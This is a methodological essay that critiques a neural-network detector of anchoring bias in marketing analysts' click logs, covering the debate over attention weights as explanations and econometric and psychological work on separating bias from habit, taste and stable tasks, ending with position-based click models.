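### A norm from lighter users

Common training uses all the data from the 800 other analysts but only a fifth of the data from the 244, so the norm comes largely from people who used the platform less. This could matter a great deal because people who are still learning a tool change how they use it, and their latest visit may predict the next one much better than a visit from five sessions earlier. The common weights would then favour recent visits. Experienced analysts with settled procedures would have weights that favour recent visits less, and the method would classify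 them as anchored because they had more experience than the people who set the norm.

The lopsided result is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If the norm were the average of the 244 analysts' own weights, their slopes would average zero, so a split of 192 downward and 29 upward would require the upward slopes to be much steeper. A simpler explanation is that the group differs from the norm, either because its members use the platform more or because personalised training changes the weights in a consistent direction. The 79 percent figure therefore depends heavily on who supplied the norm. Comparing each analyst with the other 243 would remove the difference in experience between the two groups and might produce a very different split between anchoring and recency.

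Attention weights also change with the input. To graph individual deviations, Sinha and colleagues compared each analyst's weights from the last window of personalised training with the norm from the last window of common training. The visits in these windows may differ, so a deviation may reflect the visits as well as a lasting difference between the analyst and everyone else. Running the common and personal networks on the same six visits would separate these two effects.

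### Overlapping windows

The regressions treat the random errors in the deviations as independent. A stretch of 20 visits gives 14 windows and 84 deviations, but neighbouring windows share five of their six visits. The stretch has room for only two windows that share no visits, counting the visit that each one predicts. The six deviations within a window are also dependent. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the deviations must sum to 0, and any five of them determine the sixth.

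Repeating the same evidence makes a weak trend look strong. Statisticians often judge a slope by its t value, the slope divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 usually counts as significant. Suppose the deviations in one window give a t value of 0.5, which is no evidence of a trend. If all 14 windows contained the same six deviations, the regression would treat them as 84 independent observations and give a t value of about 2.3. Real windows are not exact copies, so the distortion should be smaller, but the paper does not correct for it.

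If the tests are valid, about 12 of the 244 analysts would have significant slopes at the 5 percent level by chance alone, but the study found 221. Either most analysts' weights slope differently from the norm, or the overlap has made the tests far too lenient, or both.

To illustrate consistency, the paper shows one randomly selected analyst whose deviations slope downwards in all 17 windows. Seventeen windows require 23 visits, but the average analyst had 8.6 visits in this stage, enough for only two or three windows.

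Sinha and colleagues also checked whether the verdict depends on window length, using 97 analysts and 11 actions per visit. Windows of four and six visits gave the same verdict for 94 percent of people, but windows of eight agreed with each of the shorter ones for only 79 percent. Because one verdict is so common, much of this agreement could occur by chance. If the 97 analysts received verdicts in the same proportions as the full group, two unrelated detectors would agree on about 64 percent of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, 94 percent comes to about 0.83 and 79 percent to about 0.41. The verdicts are therefore fairly stable between four and six visits, but much less so at eight.

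Rolling windows also change what "early" means. The window for visit 20 begins at visit 14, well after the analyst started. An analyst who learned one procedure on her first day and has repeated it exactly ever since fits the study's definition of anchoring. Yet every window contains six identical visits, each equally predictive of the next, so nothing in her behaviour would lead the network to weight the early ones more heavily. The detector is better suited to finding an analyst whose next visit resembles the one six visits earlier more than the most recent one, as might happen if she rotates among six regular reports.

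### Stability of the analyst or of the network

Extended personalised training is meant to show that a deviation is a consistent feature of the analyst. However, each analyst's network starts this stage already trained on that analyst's earlier data. If the weights it gives to visits depend mostly on their position in the window, whatever the visits contain, those weights will look much the same in every window, and the consistency would come from the network rather than the analyst.

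The small amount of data makes this more likely. The connections among the visit-level LSTM's 2,048 units alone have more than 16 million parameters. In personalised training, the average analyst supplied 12.6 visits, which give six or seven windows and roughly 140 actions to predict. A network this large can fit so few actions with many different sets of attention weights. The final weights may depend on their values after common training and on how long personalised training continued.

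The results may also depend on the random seed, which determines the random numbers that training starts from. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that changing only the seed can produce noticeably different attention weights in LSTMs and other networks, and warns that interpreting these weights can therefore mislead. Sinha and colleagues do not report results for different seeds. Repeating the whole procedure with ten seeds would show how many analysts keep the same verdict.

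A control group of artificial analysts would test whether personalised training creates the slopes. Researchers could build each artificial history from many different people's windows, so that it reflected no one's habits, and then run the same personalised training. If 79 percent of these histories also came out as anchored, the original result would not be evidence about individuals. As a second control, researchers could shuffle the order of a real analyst's visits. The shuffled history would contain the same actions but no real difference between early and late visits, so the detector should return an inconclusive verdict.

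### Whether attention weights measure influence

Sinha and colleagues treat the visit weights as "degrees of influence" of earlier visits on the current one. But the weights apply to the LSTM's running summaries, and the summary after visit 6 includes whatever the LSTM has retained from visits 1 to 5. A high weight on visit 6 may therefore reflect something the analyst did during visit 1.

A toy network shows how large this effect can be. Let each visit be a single number x, and let each running summary add the new visit to 80 percent of the previous summary:

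hᵢ = xᵢ + 0.8hᵢ₋₁

If the network puts all its attention on the last summary, the decoder receives:

x₆ + 0.80x₅ + 0.64x₄ + 0.51x₃ + 0.41x₂ + 0.33x₁

Visit 1 counts a third as much as visit 6, although its attention weight is zero. A second network with no memory could reproduce these proportions by giving the six visits attention weights of 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.27. Once its decoder rescaled the total, it would make the same predictions as the first network for every history. If the first network is used as the norm and the second represents an analyst, the deviations slope downwards and the analyst is judged to be anchoring, even though both networks describe the same behaviour.

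Training may never produce such an extreme pair, but personalised training appears to adjust both the LSTM and the attention weights, and if so, one can compensate for a change in the other. *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (2019) makes the related criticism that attention over an LSTM's running summaries gives a biased measure of each variable's importance, because those summaries mix information from all the input variables.

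By then, researchers in language processing were already arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested LSTMs that process text in both directions, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They deleted words one at a time, ranked the words by how much each deletion changed the prediction, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. The correlation between the rankings (0 means no relationship, 1 means identical) was about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for posts about baseball and hockey. The correlation was about 0.375 higher on average in simpler networks that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that it was lower in the LSTMs because their summaries mix words together, as in the toy network.

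They also shuffled the attention weights among the words of a text, which often changed the prediction very little. For one negative review, they found a completely different set of weights that gave the same prediction. The original weights suggested that the network had relied on the word "waste", while the alternative ones suggested that it had relied on "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that learned attention weights are not meaningless just because other weights also work. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without training a network that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such networks and found that they could match the original predictions with quite different weights, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler model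 that processes each word on its own. When detecting diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights for all words. The learned weights evidently contained useful information about the words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the other side's finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance, and they warned against treating it as the one true account of a prediction. They distinguished a faithful explanation, which describes how the network actually reached its output, from a plausible one, which makes sense to a person. The bias detector needs faithful weights, but the survey that asked nine marketing analysts to name the patterns could only show that the interpretation was plausible.

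Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, explained why shuffling attention weights often has so little effect. An LSTM's running summaries tend to be very similar, so any weighted average of them is nearly the same. On a scale where 1 means all the summaries point in the same direction, they measured similarities from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. They then changed the training to reward more varied summaries. For film reviews, this cut the similarity from 0.69 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Across their tasks, the attention weights became a better guide to which words mattered. The technique was available two years before the log study, which used ordinary LSTMs.

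Sinha and colleagues could have adapted several of these tests. For example, they could have fixed all six visit weights at 1/6 and checked whether the network predicted visit 7 any worse. The study's results don't include predictive accuracy, and the decoder may be able to predict most actions from the ones just before them in the same visit. If equal weights worked just as well, researchers could learn little from the slopes about how the network makes its predictions. They could also give each analyst's weights to a simple model that processes every visit separately, and compare the result with that from the common weights. A more direct test would be to replace each earlier visit with a typical one and measure how much the prediction changes.

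### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Most later research concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models, which use attention throughout, and its findings are mixed. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a small attention network mathematically and found that methods which measure how the output responds to changes in the input were more informative than attention weights. One reason is that attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. In contrast, Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against using attention as an explanation contains errors. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in predictions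 that depend on context. Their defence applies to these processed weights, but the log study used the raw ones.

In some fields, researchers still accept attention as a partial explanation of how a model works. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) acknowledges the long controversy but describes a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) sets a stricter standard, stating that nobody can establish what caused an output from attention weights alone, without intervening in the network.

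Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, carried out such an intervention on four language models, increasing the attention on punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of" by 16 to 24 percent. This had no effect on two models and mixed effects on a third, and there was preliminary evidence that it harmed the fourth. They conclude that these words matter because of the information in the network's internal summaries, and that the amount of attention on them matters little. The evidence is incomplete because they confirmed the increase only over short distances, while the behavioural tests covered longer ones.

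Even interventions can mislead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the common technique of switching off one attention head, a unit that computes its own set of attention weights, and observing what changes. Two ways of switching heads off gave almost unrelated results, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The paper recommends comparing each head with matched controls on data not used to choose that head.

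Other researchers now study what produces the weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a model's attention patterns through interactions between features, the concepts the model represents internally. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for the features that cause a head to attend to a particular word.

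These findings may not apply to a small LSTM trained on clicks. The 2019 and 2020 experiments tested LSTMs with attention on top, which are closer to the bias detector, and they give stronger reasons for doubt. Overall, the research supports using attention weights to suggest which visits matter, as long as a separate test follows.

Researchers in other areas still interpret attention over time directly. *LLaTTE* (2026), which describes a large model for choosing advertisements, found spikes in the attention on events that happened 24, 48 or more hours before a user's request. It suggests that people have similar interests at similar times of day, but calls the result preliminary. Daily spikes are easier to trust than a gentle slope, because a network would be unlikely to produce them unless the data had a daily rhythm. However, they show only that behaviour at a given hour helps to predict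 behaviour at the same hour the next day.

*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a network that predicts the course of a simulated reactor accident. The network typically gives the most recent state the largest weight, about 0.29, a pattern the paper calls a "recency kernel". This pattern involves no human behaviour or cognitive bias, and arises because the reactor's latest state is the most informative about what will happen next. The bias detector subtracts the norm, which removes any recency pattern that all analysts share but leaves differences in how well each analyst's latest visit predicts the next one. Those differences can arise for reasons unrelated to bias.

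### A test with simulated analysts

A simulation could have tested the whole detector before anyone applied it to real people. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) provides a template for such a test. It used artificial 100-step sequences with the important information near the beginning, middle or end, so the correct answer was known. Ordinary LSTMs identified the important steps only when they came late. LSTMs with self-attention did not favour any period, which is mildly encouraging for the bias detector. However, the test measured saliency, which estimates each input's importance differently from attention weights, and did not check whether the attention weights were accurate.

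For the marketing platform, researchers could simulate analysts who choose among the same 33 categories of action and make between 10 and 82 visits. Some would copy their earliest visits with a set probability, and others would copy their latest one. A third group would have stable preferences but choose each visit's actions independently of earlier visits. The simulation should also include 800 lighter users, some of them still learning, to supply the norm. After all three stages of training, the researchers could count how many simulated analysts in each group were classified correctly.

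The results would also help to interpret the 79 percent. Let s be the share of truly anchored analysts whom the detector classifies as anchored, and f the share of all others whom it classifies that way by mistake. If 79 percent of analysts receive the verdict, the true share is:

true share = (0.79 − f) / (s − f)

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, about 86 percent of the analysts are anchored. With the same s, the share falls to 45 percent if f is 0.7 and to zero if f is 0.79. The study estimates neither s nor f.

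A simulation can test only whether the detector finds the patterns its programmers built in. An experiment with people would have to induce the bias. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind, in which researchers measured how people interacted with data-exploration software during a task designed to induce anchoring, and reported encouraging results. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, who had only the log, those researchers knew which influence they had introduced.

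Sinha and colleagues posted their study online in June 2022, and its public record lists no journal or conference. No later study appears to have reused the detector, tested it on simulated users or applied it to another platform.

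## Telling bias from habit, taste and a stable task

Priya and Tom, two invented marketing analysts, open the same sales report every Monday. Priya first opened it because a colleague had left it on her screen. She has used it ever since, although she could have answered her manager's question just as well with another report. Tom opens it because his manager asks for exactly those figures. After 40 weeks their logs are identical, so any method based only on clicks, including the one Sinha and colleagues used, must classify both analysts the same way.

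In week 41, the company launches products that the old report leaves out, and both managers ask about them. Tom switches to a newer report that Monday. For six more weeks, Priya opens the old one first, finds the new products missing, and only then opens the newer one. Her earlier choices had been influencing her later ones, whereas Tom had kept opening the old report because the request was the same. Nobody could have told the two apart before week 41, because habit and task led to the same click.

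Even Priya's extra clicks don't prove a habit, since she may have wanted the old figures for comparison. An analyst who simply liked the report's charts would have left the same log for the first 40 weeks.

### Past choices and lasting differences

Economists have the same problem with employment records. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. Under *true state dependence*, working last year changes later behaviour, so an otherwise identical person who had not worked then would behave differently now. Under *heterogeneity*, people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways that affect their choices in both years, so past work predicts present work without causing it. Researchers who overlook these differences will see an apparent effect of past work, which Heckman calls spurious state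 dependence.

He illustrates this with people who draw balls from their own urns, where a red ball means that the event happens. If the urns contain different mixtures and everyone puts the ball back after each draw, early draws help predict later ones only because they reveal the mixture. If each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, an early red draw makes later ones more likely. Priya's case is like an urn that gained red balls, and Tom's is like one that was entirely red from the start.

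Pooling data from people with different preferences can make past choices seem to have a large effect on later ones when they have none. Suppose 1,000 analysts choose each week between reports A and B. Half of them choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, regardless of what they chose the week before. On average, 450 analysts from the first half and 50 from the second choose A in a given week. The next week, 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50 choose it again, which is 82 percent of the 500. Of the 500 who chose B, only 90, or 18 percent, choose A the next week. Choosing A therefore seems to raise the chance of choosing it the next week by 64 percentage points, although the difference comes entirely from the analysts' preferences.

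It takes three weeks of data to distinguish this population from one in which everybody repeats last week's choice with probability 0.82. If the differences between people are fixed, the order of choices does not matter, so the sequences A-A-B and A-B-A should each occur in 4.5 percent of records. If people instead tend to repeat their last choice, A-A-B should occur in 7.4 percent of records and A-B-A in 1.6 percent.

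This test fails when the hidden cause changes slowly. Heckman allows for this with urns in which someone replaces part of the contents after each draw, regardless of the colour drawn. For example, each analyst might have an assignment that calls for either report A or report B and stays the same from one week to the next with probability 0.82. If analysts always open the report their assignment calls for, their logs have exactly the same distribution as those of people who copy their own previous choices, however many weeks the logs cover.

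Heckman could separate the explanations because he had data beyond the sequence of choices, including the women's numbers of young children and the local unemployment rate, and because he assumed a particular mathematical form for the unmeasured influences. For married American women aged 45 to 59, the coefficient on recent work experience was 1.46 in a model that ignored unmeasured differences and 0.136 in one that allowed for them. He tentatively concluded that experience had some effect in this group, but he found no such evidence for women aged 30 to 44. The unmeasured influences also faded over time, so they resemble a changing assignment more than a permanent trait.

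A temporary disruption recorded in a log can provide similar information. If report A is unavailable for one week, everyone has to use B. When A returns, people with a fixed taste or assignment should go straight back to it, while those whose last choice influences the next should tend to stay with B for a while. Researchers would have to look soon after the disruption, because this influence may fade. *Heterogeneity and Dynamic Dependence in Panel Analysis of Individual Behavior* (2022) examined Australians' employment after a health shock and concluded that experiencing an event can by itself have only temporary effects.

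Even if the analyst stayed with B, that would not establish a bias, because they may have learned to use B during the outage. Heckman likewise attributes part of the effect of past work to skills that people gain on the job.

### Streaks in short records

The obvious way to avoid mixing different people is to analyse each person's record separately and average the results. This introduces an error in the opposite direction, as Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved. Their simplest example is a fair coin that someone flips three times, writing down the result of every flip that follows a head:

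| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely. Six of them have at least one flip that follows a head. The share of those flips that land heads, averaged across the six sequences, is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6, or 5/12. This is below 1/2, so heads seem less likely after a head.

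Of the eight flips in the table that follow a head, four are heads, as expected from a fair coin. The average falls below one half because it gives each sequence the same weight, regardless of how many flips in it follow a head. HHH has two such flips, both heads, but it counts no more than THT, which has only one, a tail. In general, a tail ends the streak and leaves fewer qualifying flips in that sequence, so each of those flips gets more weight.

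Miller and Sanjurjo's theorem applies to any sequence of at least three independent trials with a constant chance of success. It shows that the expected share of successes immediately after a streak of successes is below the true chance, provided the streak is at least two trials shorter than the sequence. The error shrinks slowly as the sequence gets longer. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 0.35. For streaks of one, the error is smaller but still matters in short records. An analyst who chose between two reports at random on ten visits would have an expected repeat rate of about 0.445 after choosing A, and might appear to avoid repetition.

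This error misled researchers for three decades. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared basketball players' success after streaks of hits and misses, and concluded that players do not have a "hot hand", or spells of better shooting. Psychologists came to regard the belief as a classic cognitive illusion. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the error in the same data, they found significant evidence of streak shooting, with large effects. Believing in the hot hand is not a mistake in itself, though players and fans may still overestimate it.

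One remedy is to keep collecting data until a fixed number of trials qualify. For an existing log, researchers can shuffle each person's choices many times and compare the real order with the shuffled ones, which have the same length and therefore the same error.

Heckman points out that researchers can remove fixed differences between people by giving each person a separate intercept in the regression, which acts as that person's baseline. When records are short, however, this pushes the estimated effect of the previous choice downwards, while pooling people who differ pushes it upwards. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

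### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, had to deal with both errors. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random process is due for a reversal after a streak. A judge who has just granted asylum and holds this belief would expect the next case to be weaker. Nobody had recorded what the decision-makers expected, so the researchers looked for its effect on decisions:

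current decision = β₀ + β₁ × previous decision + controls + error

If cases arrive in random order and only their merits affect the decisions, β₁ should be zero once the controls account for differences between decision-makers. A negative value means that decision-makers alternate too much.

The main analysis accounted for differences between judges or between loan officers by using approval rates that excluded the current decision, such as the person's average in other cases, instead of giving each person a separate intercept.

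The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 US judges. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges generally heard them in the order of filing, so the judges could not alternate strong and weak cases. Overall, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. The difference rose to 3.3 points when the researchers excluded judges who granted or denied nearly everything and kept only pairs of similar cases heard on the same day. The researchers estimate that 1.6 percent of decisions in that group would have gone the other way if the previous decision had had no influence.

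Judges might also alternate because they have set themselves a quota. If so, the number of recent grants should affect their next decision regardless of the order. Judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials. There was no significant difference between a grant followed by a denial and two denials. Both mixed histories contain one grant, so a simple quota cannot explain the result.

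The asylum records do not show which decisions were correct, so Chen, Moskowitz and Shue also used an experiment in which Indian loan officers reviewed old applications, six per session in random order. The experimenters knew which loans had performed well. Officers who earned the same amount for approving a good or a bad loan were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points, but it fell to 5 when pay depended on accuracy. The officers knew that their decisions would not affect any real applicant, so a wish to be fair is unlikely to explain the pattern.

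The experiment had a flaw that could have produced the same pattern. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who worked this out would have had a sound reason to expect a bad loan after a good one. The researchers reply that nobody had told the officers the ratio, and that officers who were paid for accuracy should have exploited it more, but they alternated less.

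Baseball provides a much larger test. When a batter does not swing, the umpire must decide whether the ball passed through the strike zone. Cameras had recorded the location of about 1.5 million such pitches. With location held constant, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw another strike after a called strike, which would make the effect harder to find. The effect was stronger after correct calls than after mistakes, so umpires were probably not trying to make up for errors.

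A *sequential contrast effect*, in which a case looks worse because the previous one was good, could also explain the decisions in all three settings. Speed daters, for example, are more likely to reject someone they meet after a very attractive person. The gambler's fallacy affects what a judge expects before seeing the next case, while a contrast effect changes how the case looks once the judge sees it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue concede that records of decisions alone cannot distinguish the two. They have strong evidence that the previous decision influences the current one, but much weaker evidence about which hidden state is responsible.

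Analysts' click logs rarely allow such tests, because the analysts' own work determines the order of their visits.

### Learning from outcomes or repeating a choice

Experimenters control both the options and the outcomes in laboratory studies of learning, yet they still disagree about why people repeat their choices. In a typical task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two symbols, each of which yields points with an unknown probability. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) reports that people learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices than from outcomes that count against them. The rival explanation is *perseveration*, a tendency to repeat a choice because one has made it before, whatever its outcome.

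Both explanations start from the same model. The participant keeps an estimated value Q for each symbol and revises it after seeing an outcome R:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the revision. To model confirmation bias, researchers use one rate, α⁺, when the outcome is better than expected and another, α⁻, when it is worse. If α⁺ is larger, wins on the chosen symbol cause larger revisions than losses. When participants also see what the unchosen symbol would have paid, the pattern reverses for that symbol, because its losses confirm the choice.

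The perseveration model uses a single learning rate but adds a record of past choices, C:

P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Q₁ − Q₂) − φ(C₁ − C₂)])

Each time the participant chooses a symbol, its C moves towards 1 by a fraction τ of the remaining distance, and the other symbol's C moves towards 0 by the same fraction. Outcomes do not affect C. β sets how strongly choices depend on value, and φ sets how strongly they depend on past choices. Setting φ to zero and allowing two learning rates gives the confirmation-bias model.

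A small example shows how similar the two can look. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1, and let every Q and C start at zero, with β = 2.5. One participant has unequal learning rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and no perseveration. Another learns at a rate of 0.5 from everything but perseverates, with φ = 1.5 and τ = 0.5. These are their probabilities of choosing symbol 1 again:

| Results so far from choosing symbol 1 | Unequal learning | Perseveration |
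|---|---|---|
| One loss | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One win, then one loss | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One win | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Without either tendency, someone with a learning rate of 0.5 would repeat the choice after a win and a loss with probability 0.35. A model without φ can fit the perseverating participant's extra repetition only by making α⁻ too small, so the participant appears to discount bad news. Katahira demonstrated this problem in 2018. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) showed that the opposite error also occurs. When they fitted the perseveration model to simulated people with unequal learning rates, they found perseveration that was not in the simulation.

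They then fitted a hybrid model with both features. It recovered the true settings in simulations, so they applied it to an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions of the task. The learning rates were clearly unequal in both versions when the model left out perseveration, but the inequality disappeared when they included it.

Palminteri and colleagues found that their model fitted better than a perseveration model, but that perseveration model took account of only the most recent choice. When Sugawara and Katahira limited their hybrid model in the same way, the apparent bias remained. It disappeared only when they included earlier choices too.

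Sugawara and Katahira's reanalysis of older experiments had mixed results. In Palminteri and colleagues' data, with 20 people per version, the bias disappeared when participants saw only the outcome of their own choice. When they saw both outcomes, it became much smaller but remained statistically significant overall. Sugawara and Katahira conclude that perseveration mainly drove these choices, which is reasonable, but the second result does not rule out some confirmation bias. In Niv and colleagues' 2012 experiment on risky choices, perseveration was close to zero, and people learned faster from bad outcomes than from good ones.

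The hybrid model can distinguish only between the explanations it includes. It starts both symbols at the same value, so a participant who liked one symbol's shape from the beginning would also seem to perseverate. This is Heckman's problem, in which a lasting taste looks like an effect of past choices. Experimenters limit it by using unfamiliar abstract symbols, but the reports on a company's platform differ in usefulness, familiarity and position on the menu.

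Later research has not settled the dispute. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* treats unequal learning as an established human tendency and studies when it helps. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* uses the hybrid model to explain why some people kept choosing an avatar that seldom reacted positively. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* also includes both a learning bias and a persistence bias in its series of models, so the effects of one need not be attributed to the other.

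*From single decisions to sequential choice patterns* reports that people repeated their previous choice more when the gap between trials was short. A fixed taste should not weaken over a longer gap, so accurate timestamps could help distinguish it from perseveration. They would be less useful for distinguishing perseveration from an assigned task, because the assignment is also more likely to have changed after a long gap.

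### Habits in gym and hospital records

Perseveration in these experiments lasts for seconds or minutes, but a habit can take months to form. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) studied habits using more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of hand-washing in hospitals. The gym data covered over 30,000 people across four years, and the hospital data covered over 3,000 workers across nearly 100 shifts.

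Psychologists think of a habit as a response that familiar circumstances trigger. One study of gym attendance therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each person, to find which circumstances, such as the day of the week, best predicted that person's behaviour. Separate models kept differences between people from being mistaken for habits, as they are in a pooled log. The time since the last visit helped to predict attendance for 76 percent of gymgoers, and 69 percent were more likely to go on the same days each week.

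The researchers then tracked how predictable each person's behaviour became, and counted a habit as formed when this levelled off. Forming a habit typically took months for going to the gym and weeks for hand-washing, which contradicts the popular belief that habits take a fixed number of days to form.

Predictability alone cannot distinguish habit from stable circumstances. Someone who goes to the gym every Monday because a babysitter is free that evening is as predictable as someone who goes by habit. *Identifying App-Based Meditation Habits and the Associated Mental Health Benefits* has the same problem, because it infers habits from people using an app at similar times on consecutive days. This regularity predicted future use, even after the study controlled for how often and how long people meditated, but a regular work schedule could produce the same pattern.

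Better prediction would not be enough to distinguish a habit from a bias, a taste or a stable task either. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* tested a model that calculates the strength of a person's toothbrushing habit. The model predicted the next day's brushing no better than simple summaries of past brushing, so prediction alone gives no reason to assume a habit.

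Buyalskaya and colleagues' one piece of evidence beyond prediction was that the more predictable gymgoers responded less to an intervention meant to increase attendance. They compare this with laboratory experiments on *reward devaluation*, in which researchers make a reward less desirable and see whether the person or animal keeps working for it. Someone acting out of habit tends to carry on, while someone pursuing the reward stops.

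The comparison is imperfect because the gym intervention added a reason to go without removing an old one. The parent with the babysitter might also ignore it because they have no other free evening. A closer test would remove the reason for the usual visit, for example by moving a favourite class from Monday to Wednesday. People who came for the class should switch to Wednesday, while people with a Monday habit should keep coming on Mondays, at least for a while.

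The hospital data have a different weakness. Recording began when workers received electronic badges that tracked their hand-washing, and some of them probably had the habit already. The researchers treated the badges as a "shock" and assumed that workers might have to rebuild their habit from that day. But people who know they are newly monitored may change their behaviour at first and then gradually settle down, so some of the weeks attributed to habit formation may reflect workers getting used to the badges.

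## Separating what people noticed from what they wanted

A search company can change the order of its results at any time, whereas researchers who study habits usually have to wait for something to disrupt a routine. These changes help click models for ranked lists infer, without labels, whether people noticed a result.

The hidden state is *examination*, meaning whether a person looked at an item, as distinct from whether they wanted it. Examination helps to explain position bias, because people look more often at items near the top of a list, even when items further down would suit them better. A company that treated every click as approval would therefore keep promoting the items it had already placed first.

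### The examination hypothesis

Most click models start from the examination hypothesis:

P(click) = P(examined at this position) × P(item is relevant)

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, define the simplest version of this separation, the position-based model. It calculates the probability of a click by multiplying the probability that the person looks at the item, which depends only on its position, by the probability that the item is relevant, which depends only on the search and the item. "Relevant" means that the person would click on the item after looking at it. The model therefore assumes that people never click on something they have not looked at, and that an item's position affects whether they look at it but not what they think of it.

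Suppose people click on item A 40 percent of the time in position 1 and on item B 20 percent of the time in position 2. Two very different explanations fit these rates:

| | People look less at position 2 | People want B less |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of position 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Examination of position 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Relevance of A | 40% | 40% |
| Relevance of B | 40% | 20% |
| Clicks on A after a swap | 20% | 40% |
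| Clicks on B after a swap | 40% | 20% |

The first four rows give the explanations, and the last two show what each predicts if the search engine swaps the items. *CLAX* (2025), a library of click models, includes the extreme version of each explanation, with one model that predicts clicks from rank alone and another that predicts them from the document alone. Before the swap, both models would fit the clicks on these two items perfectly.

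Both explanations may also be partly right. If people click on A 28 percent of the time after it moves to position 2, they examine position 2 only 70 percent as often as position 1 (0.28/0.40), and B is about 71 percent as relevant as A (0.20/0.28). These estimates don't use B's click rate in position 1, so that rate can test the examination hypothesis, which predicts about 29 percent (0.20/0.70). A very different rate would show that the hypothesis is wrong for these items.

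Swapping items between positions reveals only relative examination rates. Rates of 100 percent for position 1 and 70 percent for position 2 would produce the same clicks as rates of 80 and 56 percent with items 1.25 times as relevant. Researchers usually set the rate for position 1 to 100 percent by convention. This is harmless for ranking because it doesn't change the order of the items, but clicks alone cannot show how many people noticed the first result.

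### Estimating both factors from clicks

Real logs contain millions of items, so researchers often estimate the two factors with *expectation-maximisation*, which starts with guesses, uses them to estimate what probably happened in each case, and revises the guesses to match.

Suppose a search engine shows B 1,000 times in position 2 and people click on it 200 times. The researcher first guesses that people examine position 2 with probability 0.6 and that B is relevant with probability 0.5. Under the hypothesis, every click means that the person examined B and found it relevant. A missing click has three possible explanations, and Bayes' rule gives their probabilities:

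- The person looked at B and did not want it: (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.7 = 3/7.
- The person would have wanted B but did not look: (0.4 × 0.5) / 0.7 = 2/7.
- The person did not look and would not have wanted it: (0.4 × 0.5) / 0.7 = 2/7.

The 0.7 is the probability of no click under the current guesses. Adding the 200 clicks to the expected counts from the 800 cases without a click gives 543 examinations (200 + 800 × 3/7) and 429 cases in which B was relevant (200 + 800 × 2/7), so the revised estimates are 0.543 and 0.429. They imply a click rate of 23 percent, closer to the actual 20 percent than the original 30. The researcher repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

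If B appears only in position 2, and no other item ever appears there, the procedure settles at about 0.51 for examination and 0.39 for relevance. Swapping the two starting guesses gives 0.39 and 0.51 instead. Both answers predict a click rate of exactly 20 percent, so the starting guesses alone determine which one the procedure reaches. When items move between positions, each examination rate has to fit many items and each relevance has to fit several positions, which can remove this ambiguity.

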